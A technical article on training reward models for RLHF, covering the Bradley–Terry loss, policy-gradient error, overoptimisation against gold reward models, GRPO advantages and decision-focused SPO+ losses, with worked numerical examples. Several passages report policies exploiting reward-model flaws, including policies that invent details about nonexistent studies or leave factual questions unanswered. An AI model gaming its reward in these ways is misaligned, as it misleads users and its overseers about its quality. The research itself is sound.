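# Training reward models to be accurate where their errors change the policy update

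## How a reward model steers a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People compare pairs of the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that the second scores its responses higher. The first model is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The second is the *reward model*, which gives each response a single number. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps (collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy) and notes that developers in practice repeat the steps or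 run them side by side. In the last step, human judgements reach the policy only through the reward model's scores, so mistakes in the scores can become mistakes in the policy.

Reinforcement learning on language models can do without a learned reward when a program can score the output, for example by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on such training, recommends these checks wherever a task allows them, because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, while a policy can find flaws in a learned approximation. The book acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check, so developers use both. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on the open model of that name, verifiers score logic, code and science questions, and a learned reward model scores responses to tasks without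 a verifier by comparing each one with a fixed reference. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that adding chat prompts to maths training, with one reward model scoring both, kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains in open-ended tasks. In one stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters supplies all the rewards. Its developers found instruction-following prompts unsuitable for that stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met complex constraints.

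### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is trained on a set of comparisons between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One system answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. Each of the dataset's thousands of records stores a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

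To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Write $\Delta$ for the reward of $y_w$ minus the reward of $y_l$. The probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$ is then

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

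In other words, the log-odds of the preference equal the difference in reward. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta),$$

averaged over the dataset. If the reward model scores both responses alike, it predicts a coin toss and the loss is 0.69. With the preferred response two points ahead, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. With the preferred response two points behind, the loss is 2.13.

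This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The average also gives every stored comparison the same weight, even if the policy would never write either response.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's final internal state into one number. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, notes that developers commonly train on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting.

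### From scores to a policy update

Training the policy means raising the average score of its responses without letting it wander too far from where it began. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the frozen copy, averaged over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain the term as a guard against an imperfect reward model, since a policy that is free to drift may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

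Most algorithms climb this objective by following the *policy gradient*. For the reward term it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The second factor is the *score function* (a name from statistics, unrelated to the reward model's scores). It is the direction in which to change the parameters to make response $y$ more probable. The first factor, the *advantage* $A$, is the response's reward minus the average reward of the policy's responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage moves the parameters towards the response, a negative one moves them away from it, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push. The expectation runs over responses that the policy writes at present, so a response it almost never writes contributes almost nothing.

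Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely, and the score function averages to zero. A constant multiplied by the score function therefore also averages to zero. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the subtraction does, however, reduce the noise in the gradient, which the algorithm has to estimate from a few samples.

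Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3, so the estimated advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3. The update makes the fourth response more likely and the first two less likely, and the third contributes nothing to it. If the scores had been 101, 102, 103 and 106, the update would have been the same.

Common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and in how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

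- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward to expect at each point in a response, and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also clips the ratio between a response's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced it, which removes the incentive to move further once the ratio has left a narrow band.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no additional network. It compares each response with the average of the other responses sampled for the prompt, so the response that scored 6 above has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4.
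- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns the advantage of 3 into about 1.6. It keeps PPO's clipping.

PPO and RLOO usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. *Best-of-n* selection is a simpler procedure that changes no parameters. It samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers like it because it optimizes against a reward model with little compute and the resulting KL divergence has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

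### Gold reward models and overoptimisation

It is hard to measure whether a higher score means a better response, because the *true reward*, the quality that the feedback is supposed to reflect, is not available as a number, and collecting new human judgements at every stage of training is expensive. Experimenters therefore use a stronger reward model's scores in place of the true reward. This *gold reward model* labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. The experimenters can then score any response with both models.

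Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they kept 10% of the pairs for validation. Their fitted reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against a fitted model with PPO or best-of-n, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first, then flattened and fell. This is an example of *overoptimisation*, which is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls.

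Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ under best-of-n and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves early on, and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and further selection makes the responses worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty only acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance, although they warned that this result could depend on their settings.

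Those experiments used GPT-3-era models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula still described the results well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, so these methods seem to overoptimize too.

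Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparisons improve a reward model. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the best gold score that each fitted reward model could deliver. The gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (it explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest reward model, against 99.2%), so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. In their theory, doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. The theory assumes, however, that the experimenter picks the comparisons with no knowledge of the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. They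 tested best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples, but did not train a policy.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies using RLOO with a small KL penalty and scored them with the average of two gold models. The gold score levelled off rather than collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and an exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger decline. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in nearly all their runs, which may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

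A gold model also makes errors. Wang and colleagues checked theirs against two language-model judges from an unrelated family, which agreed with it on about 85% and 86% of pairs. That is high enough to trust large differences in gold score, but small ones warrant caution.

### The objective mismatch

The argument that an accurate model can still be the wrong tool for improving a policy is older than RLHF on chatbots. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the environment's next state from its current state and an action, and uses the predictions to choose actions. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, summarises a problem that he and three colleagues called *objective mismatch* in 2020. Developers train the dynamics model to predict accurately, but they want good control, and a better predictor can yield a worse policy.

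In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra applied the argument to RLHF. Developers fit the reward model to agree with held-out human preferences, on which it typically reaches 60% to 75% accuracy. They then optimise the policy to maximise the reward model's score, and take a rising score as a sign of a better policy. Lambert and Calandra object that nobody has established the link between these stages. Their position paper argues for the mismatch more than it measures it.

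Later evidence suggests that accuracy still matters. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites work from 2025 that compared several measures of reward models with the results of RLHF and found that accuracy on human preferences predicted those results best. Gao and colleagues had also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size.

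Reward models with the same accuracy can lead policies to nearly opposite failures. Wang and colleagues matched two reward models at 79.8% held-out accuracy, one built on the Qwen3 language model and one on Llama 3.2, and trained policies from both families against each. Overoptimisation, measured as the share of the gain not reflected in the gold score, hardly depended on the reward model. It was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. But when asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama-based one did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The experiment used small models and a single matched pair of reward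 models, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

The Bradley–Terry loss averages over a fixed set of comparisons, weighting each equally. The policy gradient averages over responses sampled from the current policy and multiplies each reward by a score function that does not appear in the loss. A reward error that adds substantially to the loss may therefore barely change the update, while a smaller error elsewhere may reverse it. Which errors matter also changes as the policy moves away from the responses in the comparison set.

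## Which reward errors reach the update

The policy gradient is linear in the reward, so the effect of reward errors on it has an exact formula. Write $r$ for the true reward, $\hat r$ for the reward model's score and $e=\hat r-r$ for the reward error, and shorten the score function to $s(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, so the plain reward can take the place of the advantage. Computing the gradient with each reward and taking the difference gives

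$$\hat g-g=\mathbb{E}[\hat r\,s]-\mathbb{E}[r\,s]=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e(x,y)\,s(x,y)\big].$$

This difference, the *gradient error*, is the reward error times the score function, averaged over responses sampled from the current policy. The KL penalty cancels because it contributes the same amount to both gradients.

The gradient error is a vector with one entry per policy parameter. Its Euclidean norm measures how far off the update is, and the cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$ shows whether the update still points the right way. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the same norm to train dynamics models, so that policy gradients computed with them stay close to the true ones.

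### Errors that drop out

Like a baseline, a constant added to every score for a prompt doesn't change the expected policy update. An error shared by nearly all of the policy's likely responses is almost a constant, so it has almost no effect.

Errors on responses that the policy almost never gives have little effect, because the average weights each error by the response's probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this for a simple policy with one prompt and fixed features for each response. In that policy, a response's effect on its own log-odds is the product of its probability, its advantage and the squared length of its feature vector. They also prove that errors confined to improbable responses barely change a whole training run, provided the probability of those responses is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of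 the run. In a language model, improbable tokens tend to have longer score functions than near-certain ones, so a rare response can affect the update somewhat more than its probability alone would imply.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose two paraphrases have the same score function, so any parameter change raises or lowers both together, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If the reward model overrates the first by 0.1 and underrates the second by 0.2, their contributions to the gradient error are $0.4\times0.1=0.04$ and $0.2\times(-0.2)=-0.04$ times the shared score, so the gradient is still correct. More generally, errors uncorrelated with every entry of the score function leave the expected gradient unchanged.

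A large policy has many such error patterns, because a policy with $d$ parameters imposes only $d$ conditions on the errors, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ responses of ten tokens. But a real update uses a few hundred or a few thousand sampled responses, and with billions of parameters their score functions will almost never cancel exactly. Errors whose effect on the update averages to zero therefore still add noise to each batch.

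### A worked example

Take one prompt with four possible responses and a *tabular softmax* policy. Such a policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The score function of response $y$ then has a simple form. Its entry for the logit of response $z$ is $1-\pi(z)$ if $z=y$, and $-\pi(z)$ otherwise. Averaging the reward times this entry gives

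$$g_z=\pi(z)\big(r(z)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Each logit therefore moves by the response's probability times its advantage.

The true average reward is $0.6\times0.5+0.3\times0.7+0.09\times0.2=0.528$. Model 1 makes one very large error, giving the worst response, D, a score of 1.0. Model 2 makes two small errors that erase the difference between the two most common responses, A and B.

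| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| True reward | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model 1's score | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Model 2's score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| True gradient | −0.0168 | 0.0516 | −0.0295 | −0.0053 |
| Gradient with model 1 | −0.0228 | 0.0486 | −0.0304 | 0.0046 |
| Gradient with model 2 | 0.0252 | 0.0126 | −0.0322 | −0.0056 |

With model 1, the gradient hardly changes. D's entry has the wrong sign but is tiny, and the other three entries are close to their true values. With model 2, the average score rises to 0.558, so A's advantage changes from −0.028 to +0.042. The update now raises A's logit when it should lower it, and by twice as much as it raises B's.

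| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 (A and B tie) |
| Squared error weighted by the policy's probabilities | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Length of the gradient error | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| Cosine with the true gradient | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Model 2's mean squared error is one-fiftieth of model 1's, and its ranking accuracy is clearly higher. But for a small step of a given size, the gain in true reward is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. A step using model 1 gives 98% of the gain that the true reward would have given, and a step using model 2 gives 31%.

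Weighting each squared error by the response's probability removes most of model 1's penalty, but it still leaves the two models almost level. One reason is that the gradient multiplies each error by the response's probability before squaring, so the probability is squared too. D's error counts for 0.01 in the weighted average but adds only about $0.01^2\times1.44=0.00014$ to the squared length of the gradient error, where 1.44 is the squared length of D's score function.

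The other reason is that squaring discards the signs of the errors. Model 2 overrates A and underrates B, and these errors reinforce each other because raising A and raising B are largely opposite changes. If it had overrated both by 0.1, its mean squared error and weighted error would have been the same, but its gradient error would have fallen from 0.057 to 0.011, slightly less than model 1's.

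### The same two models under a larger step

Now replace the small step with the largest one that the KL-regularised objective allows, which is to jump straight to its maximum. Let the current policy be the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt turns it into $\tau\log Z(x)-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe this optimum as a weighted geometric average of two preferences, the reference policy's and the reward's.

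A reward error of $\epsilon$ multiplies a response's weight by $\exp(\epsilon/\tau)$. With a penalty of $\tau=0.1$, model 1's error of 1.0 multiplies D's weight by about 22,000. This raises D's probability from 1% to 34% and lowers the policy's true reward from 0.528 to about 0.43. Updating with model 2 instead keeps the ratio of A to B unchanged and removes nearly all of C and D, which raises the true reward to about 0.57. An accurate reward model would have raised it to 0.66.

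So the ranking of the two reward models reverses, even though the policy, prompt and errors are the same and only the size and form of the step have changed. With a penalty of $\tau=0.2$ the two models tie at about 0.56, and with stronger penalties model 1 is ahead again. Which errors matter therefore can't be determined without specifying the step. Small steps don't permanently remove the danger, because even the small gradient step with model 1 raises D's probability slightly, and many such steps can compound the increase.

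### How other updates use the reward

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general way to reason about which reward errors matter. They study finite decision problems and treat anything computed from a reward, such as an optimal policy, as a function $f$ of that reward. Two rewards are equivalent for $f$ if they produce the same output, so a learner that needs only that output can use either. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that cannot be distinguished using the data are equivalent for that purpose. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a change to the reward leaves an intermediate result unchanged, it leaves anything computed from that result unchanged too. For instance, an optimiser that uses only the policy gradient cannot respond to a reward error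 that doesn't change the gradient.

Common updates differ a good deal in what they lose.

| Update | What it depends on | Changes to a prompt's scores that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Expected policy gradient | Each response's deviation from the average, weighted by its probability | Adding a constant, or any error uncorrelated with the score function |
| KL-regularised optimum | The exponential of the score divided by $\tau$ | Adding a constant |
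| GRPO | Each response's deviation from its group's average, in standard deviations | Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive factor |
| GRPO with groups of two | Which response has the higher score | Any change that keeps the order |
| Best-of-n | Which response has the highest score | Any change that keeps the same response on top |

Unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons covering every response would determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt. Every update in the table ignores that constant, so the choice of update wouldn't matter with unlimited data. A model fitted to limited data always has other errors, and the training loss determines how those errors are distributed.

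The entries for GRPO follow from its advantage formula. Vojnovic and Yun point out that in a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1, or zero for a tie, however large the difference in reward. As the group grows, the advantage approaches the response's deviation from the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. They also show that GRPO with its usual KL penalty does not settle at the exponential optimum above, even with a perfect reward model. The policy it settles at scales the reference probabilities by a different increasing function of the advantage.

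Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO insensitive to a reward model that exaggerates or compresses all its scores for a prompt, but it also magnifies small errors when the true rewards hardly differ. Suppose four responses are equally good and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of −0.58 and the last 1.73, the same as if only the last response had been correct. Lambert notes that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which also reduces the weight on hard prompts where one response in many succeeds. Its advantages are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor.

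*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, GRPO maximises an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, averaged over prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much each prompt counts, but raising the probability of a correct answer on any prompt still raises the objective. When the reward is a sum of several scores, this division corrects a wrong scale in the total, but *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the individual scores can change which responses GRPO's advantages rank higher.

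When GRPO samples groups of four in the four-response example, 96% of groups don't contain D, and model 1 gives exactly the true advantages in those groups. In the remaining 4%, it can reverse the sign of an advantage. For a group of A, A, B and D, D's advantage is +1.6 when it should be −1.6. Model 2's errors are smaller but much more frequent. About 52% of groups contain both A and B and nothing else. The true rewards would favour B in these groups, but model 2 scores all four responses 0.6, so the policy learns nothing from them.

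Best-of-n depends only on which response the reward model scores highest. With four samples and ties broken at random, model 1 gives an average true reward of 0.63 and model 2 gives 0.57. With 100 samples, D appears in 63% of the sets and model 1 ranks it first whenever it does, so model 1's average drops to 0.26 while model 2's stays at 0.57. The natural measure of error for best-of-n is regret, the true reward lost by picking the wrong response.

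### Wrong orderings within a group

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a reward model around the comparisons that GRPO makes. They argue that GRPO needs an accurate ranking of the responses within each group, and that any *ranking inversion*, a pair scored in the wrong order, produces misleading gradients for the policy.

That is too strong as a general rule, because how much an inversion distorts the advantages depends on how far apart the two rewards are and on the other scores in the group. If the scores from the earlier example, 1, 2, 3 and 6, are the true rewards, the advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3 before any division. If the reward model swaps the two lowest scores, the advantages become −1, −2, 0 and 3, and their cosine with the true ones is still 0.93. If it swaps the highest and lowest scores, the cosine is −0.79.

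An error on one response can also affect the others through the average reward. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with true rewards of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40 and estimated rewards of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The second response is the best and should have an advantage of +0.06. With the estimates it gets −0.007, and more than half of that shift comes from the overrated first response, which raises the average. The method attaches an uncertainty interval to each score and gives less weight to comparisons with wide intervals. This brings the second response's advantage back above zero, but only to 0.0025, and the first response still has by far the largest advantage.

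Yang and colleagues, working on machine translation, objected to scoring each translation separately with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score. When given fluent translations one at a time, such a model often gives the maximum score to several that differ in quality. Across seven datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of translations when it scored them separately, and to between 22% and 40% when it was given the whole group. If all the translations in a group get the maximum score, their advantages are zero, as with model 2's tie between A and B.

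The group relative reward model (GRRM) takes the source text and up to four translations together, then writes a comparison, a ranking, and finally a score for each translation. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and is trained on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro annotated. A reinforcement-learning stage then rewards it for the share of pairs it orders correctly and for getting the gaps between scores right.

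Yang and colleagues compared GRRM with a Bradley–Terry reward model and with a generative model that scores translations separately, both built on the same language model. They measured how often each model ordered translations correctly on human-rated benchmarks and on a hard set of idioms, slang and specialist terms. They then trained translation policies against each reward model using groups of four, and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the translations out of 100.

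| | Pairs ordered correctly, average | Pairs ordered correctly, hard set | Policy, Chinese to English | Policy, English to Chinese | Policy, English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Separate generative scores | 48.6% | 38.4% | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | 62.1% | 58.8% | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| GRRM | 64.4% | 73.9% | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

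The choice of reward model made almost no difference for translation into English. It made a large difference for translation out of English, where policies trained against the two other reward models tended to answer in English instead of the target language, an error those reward models didn't penalise.

Ranking accuracy did not predict this. On human-rated English-to-Chinese translations, the Bradley–Terry model ordered 66.5% of pairs correctly and GRRM only 62.1%, yet the policy trained against the Bradley–Terry model hardly improved. The benchmark's translations came from existing translation systems, which presumably rarely answer in the wrong language, so it would not have tested for the error that mattered.

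The experiment is weaker evidence for ranking whole groups at once, because GRRM differs from the Bradley–Terry model both in reasoning in writing and in seeing the other translations. A policy trained against BLEURT, an older metric that scores each translation separately against a human reference, also avoided the collapse and reached 82.0 on the seven languages. The training configuration also departs from the formula in Yang and colleagues' argument by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, so the size of a scoring error matters as well as whether it changes the order. The runs scale the rewards to between 0 and 0.1 to shrink the gradient, which would have no effect if the division were still there.

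Yang and colleagues say one weakness of GRRM is that it may give a high score to the best of a bad group. This matters little under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average and so would remove the overall level of quality from any reward model's scores.

### An inaccurate fit with an exact gradient

If only some errors reach the gradient, a reward model could in principle be wrong about most things and still produce a perfect update. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that a least-squares fit produces a perfect update when its features include the policy's score function. Their proof covers general decision problems, where the learned function predicts the long-term reward of an action in a state. When the whole response counts as one action, the long-term reward is the response's reward, and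 the proof takes a few lines.

Let the reward model be a weighted sum of the entries of the score function, $f_w(x,y)=w^\top s(x,y)$. Choose the weights $w$ to minimise the squared error over the policy's own responses,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-f_w(x,y))^2\big].$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. Since the derivative of $f_w$ with respect to $w$ is $s$, this means

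$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-f_w(x,y))\,s(x,y)\big]=0.$$

The left-hand side is the negative of the gradient error, so $\mathbb{E}[f_w\,s]=\mathbb{E}[r\,s]$ and the fitted model gives the true gradient. This still holds if the model has extra features, because the derivative with respect to the weights on the score function must still be zero. Sutton and colleagues call such a function *compatible* with the policy.

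The fit can be poor in every other respect. Suppose the policy in the four-response example has only one adjustable parameter, which raises or lowers B's logit. Its score function is 0.7 for B and −0.3 for each of the others. The least-squares weight is $0.0516/0.21\approx0.246$, so the model gives B a score of 0.172 and A, C and D each −0.074, which overstates D's advantage by 0.45. The gradient still equals the true value, 0.0516, because this policy can only move B against the rest, and its gradient depends only on how B compares with their average. The tabular policy can move every response separately, so the compatible fit has to recover every advantage exactly, and the theorem does not reduce the accuracy required.

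A compatible function averages to zero for each prompt, so it approximates the advantage rather than the reward. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the fit has to get the relative values of actions in a state right, but not their absolute level or how that level varies from state to state. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) reached a parallel result for *actor-critic* methods, in which one learned function (the critic) evaluates the actions of another (the actor). They show that the critic's features should span a space that the actor's parameters determine.

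For a large language model, the result is more useful for describing the goal than for reaching it. A policy with 8 billion trainable parameters has a score function with 8 billion entries, and computing it for one response takes a full backward pass through the network. The reward model would also need 8 billion weights. Training only a small adapter, a set of weights added to the policy, would cut these numbers to millions and reduce the number of conditions on the errors accordingly. An ordinary reward model computes its own features, and there is no reason to expect them to include the policy's score function.

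The number of labels is an even tighter limit. Each labelled response supplies one equation for the weights, so when there are fewer labels than parameters, many different weights fit the labels perfectly. On the labelled responses, the fitted model gives the same gradient as the labels. It can only help when it scores new responses, and there the theorem guarantees an exact gradient only if the fit minimises the error over the policy's whole distribution, not over a sample.

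The choice of loss also matters. If a Bradley–Terry model is fit with the same features on pairs drawn from the policy, then at the minimum of the loss, the errors in its predicted preference probabilities are uncorrelated with the difference between the two score functions. When the two rewards are close, the probability is nearly linear in their difference, so this condition is almost the one the theorem needs. When the rewards are far apart, the probability curve flattens and the two conditions differ more.

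An exact fit holds for only one policy, because an update changes both the score function and the distribution over which the fit takes its average. Sutton and colleagues prove that alternating between fitting and updating brings the true gradient to zero in the limit, but their proof requires a new fit before every step.

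## Loss functions that score the decision

Operations researchers found that accurate predictions don't always lead to good decisions in problems such as delivery routing. A company predicts the travel time on every road from the weather, the hour and recent traffic, and a solver then finds the quickest route for those times. A large error on a road that no sensible route uses does no harm, but a small error can make the solver choose a slow route. *Decision-focused learning* trains the predictor on the quality of the resulting decision rather than on prediction error. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, credit work from 2009 with doing this for unconstrained quadratic problems, and develop the approach for problems with known constraints and an objective that is linear in the unknown quantities.

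Picking the best of several responses is a problem of this kind. Each response's cost is the negative of its reward, and the decision is a list of probabilities that sum to one. Because the objective is linear, the best decision puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, as best-of-n does with its sampled candidates.

### Regret as a loss

Write $y^*$ for the response with the highest true reward and $\hat y$ for the one that the reward model scores highest. The regret of picking $\hat y$ is then

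$$r(y^*)-r(\hat y).$$

Elmachtoub and Grigas call this the SPO loss, after the title of their paper. If several responses tie for the top score, they count the worst of them. If they counted the best instead, a model could reach zero loss by giving every response the same score, since the best response would be among those tied.

In the four-response example, the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. Model 1 scores D at 1.0 and the others correctly, so choosing its top-scored response gives D and a regret of 0.7. Model 2 scores both A and B at 0.6. Its regret is 0.2 if the tie goes to A and zero if it goes to B, and its SPO loss is 0.2 because SPO loss assumes the worst tie-break. For a small gradient step, however, model 1 was the better of the two. A decision-focused loss therefore has to represent the decision the scores will actually be used for, and a loss based on a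 gradient step differs from the SPO loss used here.

Regret is also nearly useless for gradient descent, which relies on how the loss responds to small changes in a score. If model 1's score for D falls from 1.0 to 0.9, or even to 0.71, the regret is still 0.7. Just below 0.70, B becomes the top-scoring option and the regret drops to zero. The derivative is zero on both sides of this jump and doesn't exist at the jump itself. With only two options, regret reduces to counting wrong choices, and minimising such a count can be computationally intractable.

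### The SPO+ surrogate

The usual remedy is a *surrogate loss*, which *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes as a loss that has non-zero gradients and still falls as regret falls. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived the SPO+ surrogate through three upper bounds on regret, and the derivation is short when the decision is which response to pick.

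Every response tied for the top has the score $\max\hat r$. For these responses, the term $\alpha(\hat r(y)-\max\hat r)$ is zero whatever the number $\alpha$, so adding it changes nothing. The regret is therefore the largest value, among the top-scoring responses, of

$$r(y^*)-r(y)+\alpha\big(\hat r(y)-\max\hat r\big).$$

1. Take the largest value over all the responses instead of only the top-scoring ones. This can only raise the result. A large enough $\alpha$ penalises the lower-scoring responses so heavily that the bound is exact.
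2. Fix $\alpha$ at 2.
3. Replace $\max\hat r$ with $\hat r(y^*)$, which is never larger, so the result can only rise again.

What remains is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}=\max_y\Big[\big(r(y^*)-r(y)\big)-2\big(\hat r(y^*)-\hat r(y)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is the largest value, across all responses, of the true gap to the best response minus twice the predicted gap. It is convex in the scores because it is a maximum of linear functions. The third bound makes it convex by removing the term $-2\max\hat r$, which is concave.

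| True gap minus twice the predicted gap | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| B (the best response) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |
| D | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 |
| SPO+ loss | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret | 0.7 | at most 0.2 |

Model 1's loss exceeds its regret by 0.6. The third bound causes all of this excess because it replaces D's score of 1.0 with B's score of 0.7 and counts the 0.3 difference twice. In model 2, B ties for the top score, so the bound is exact.

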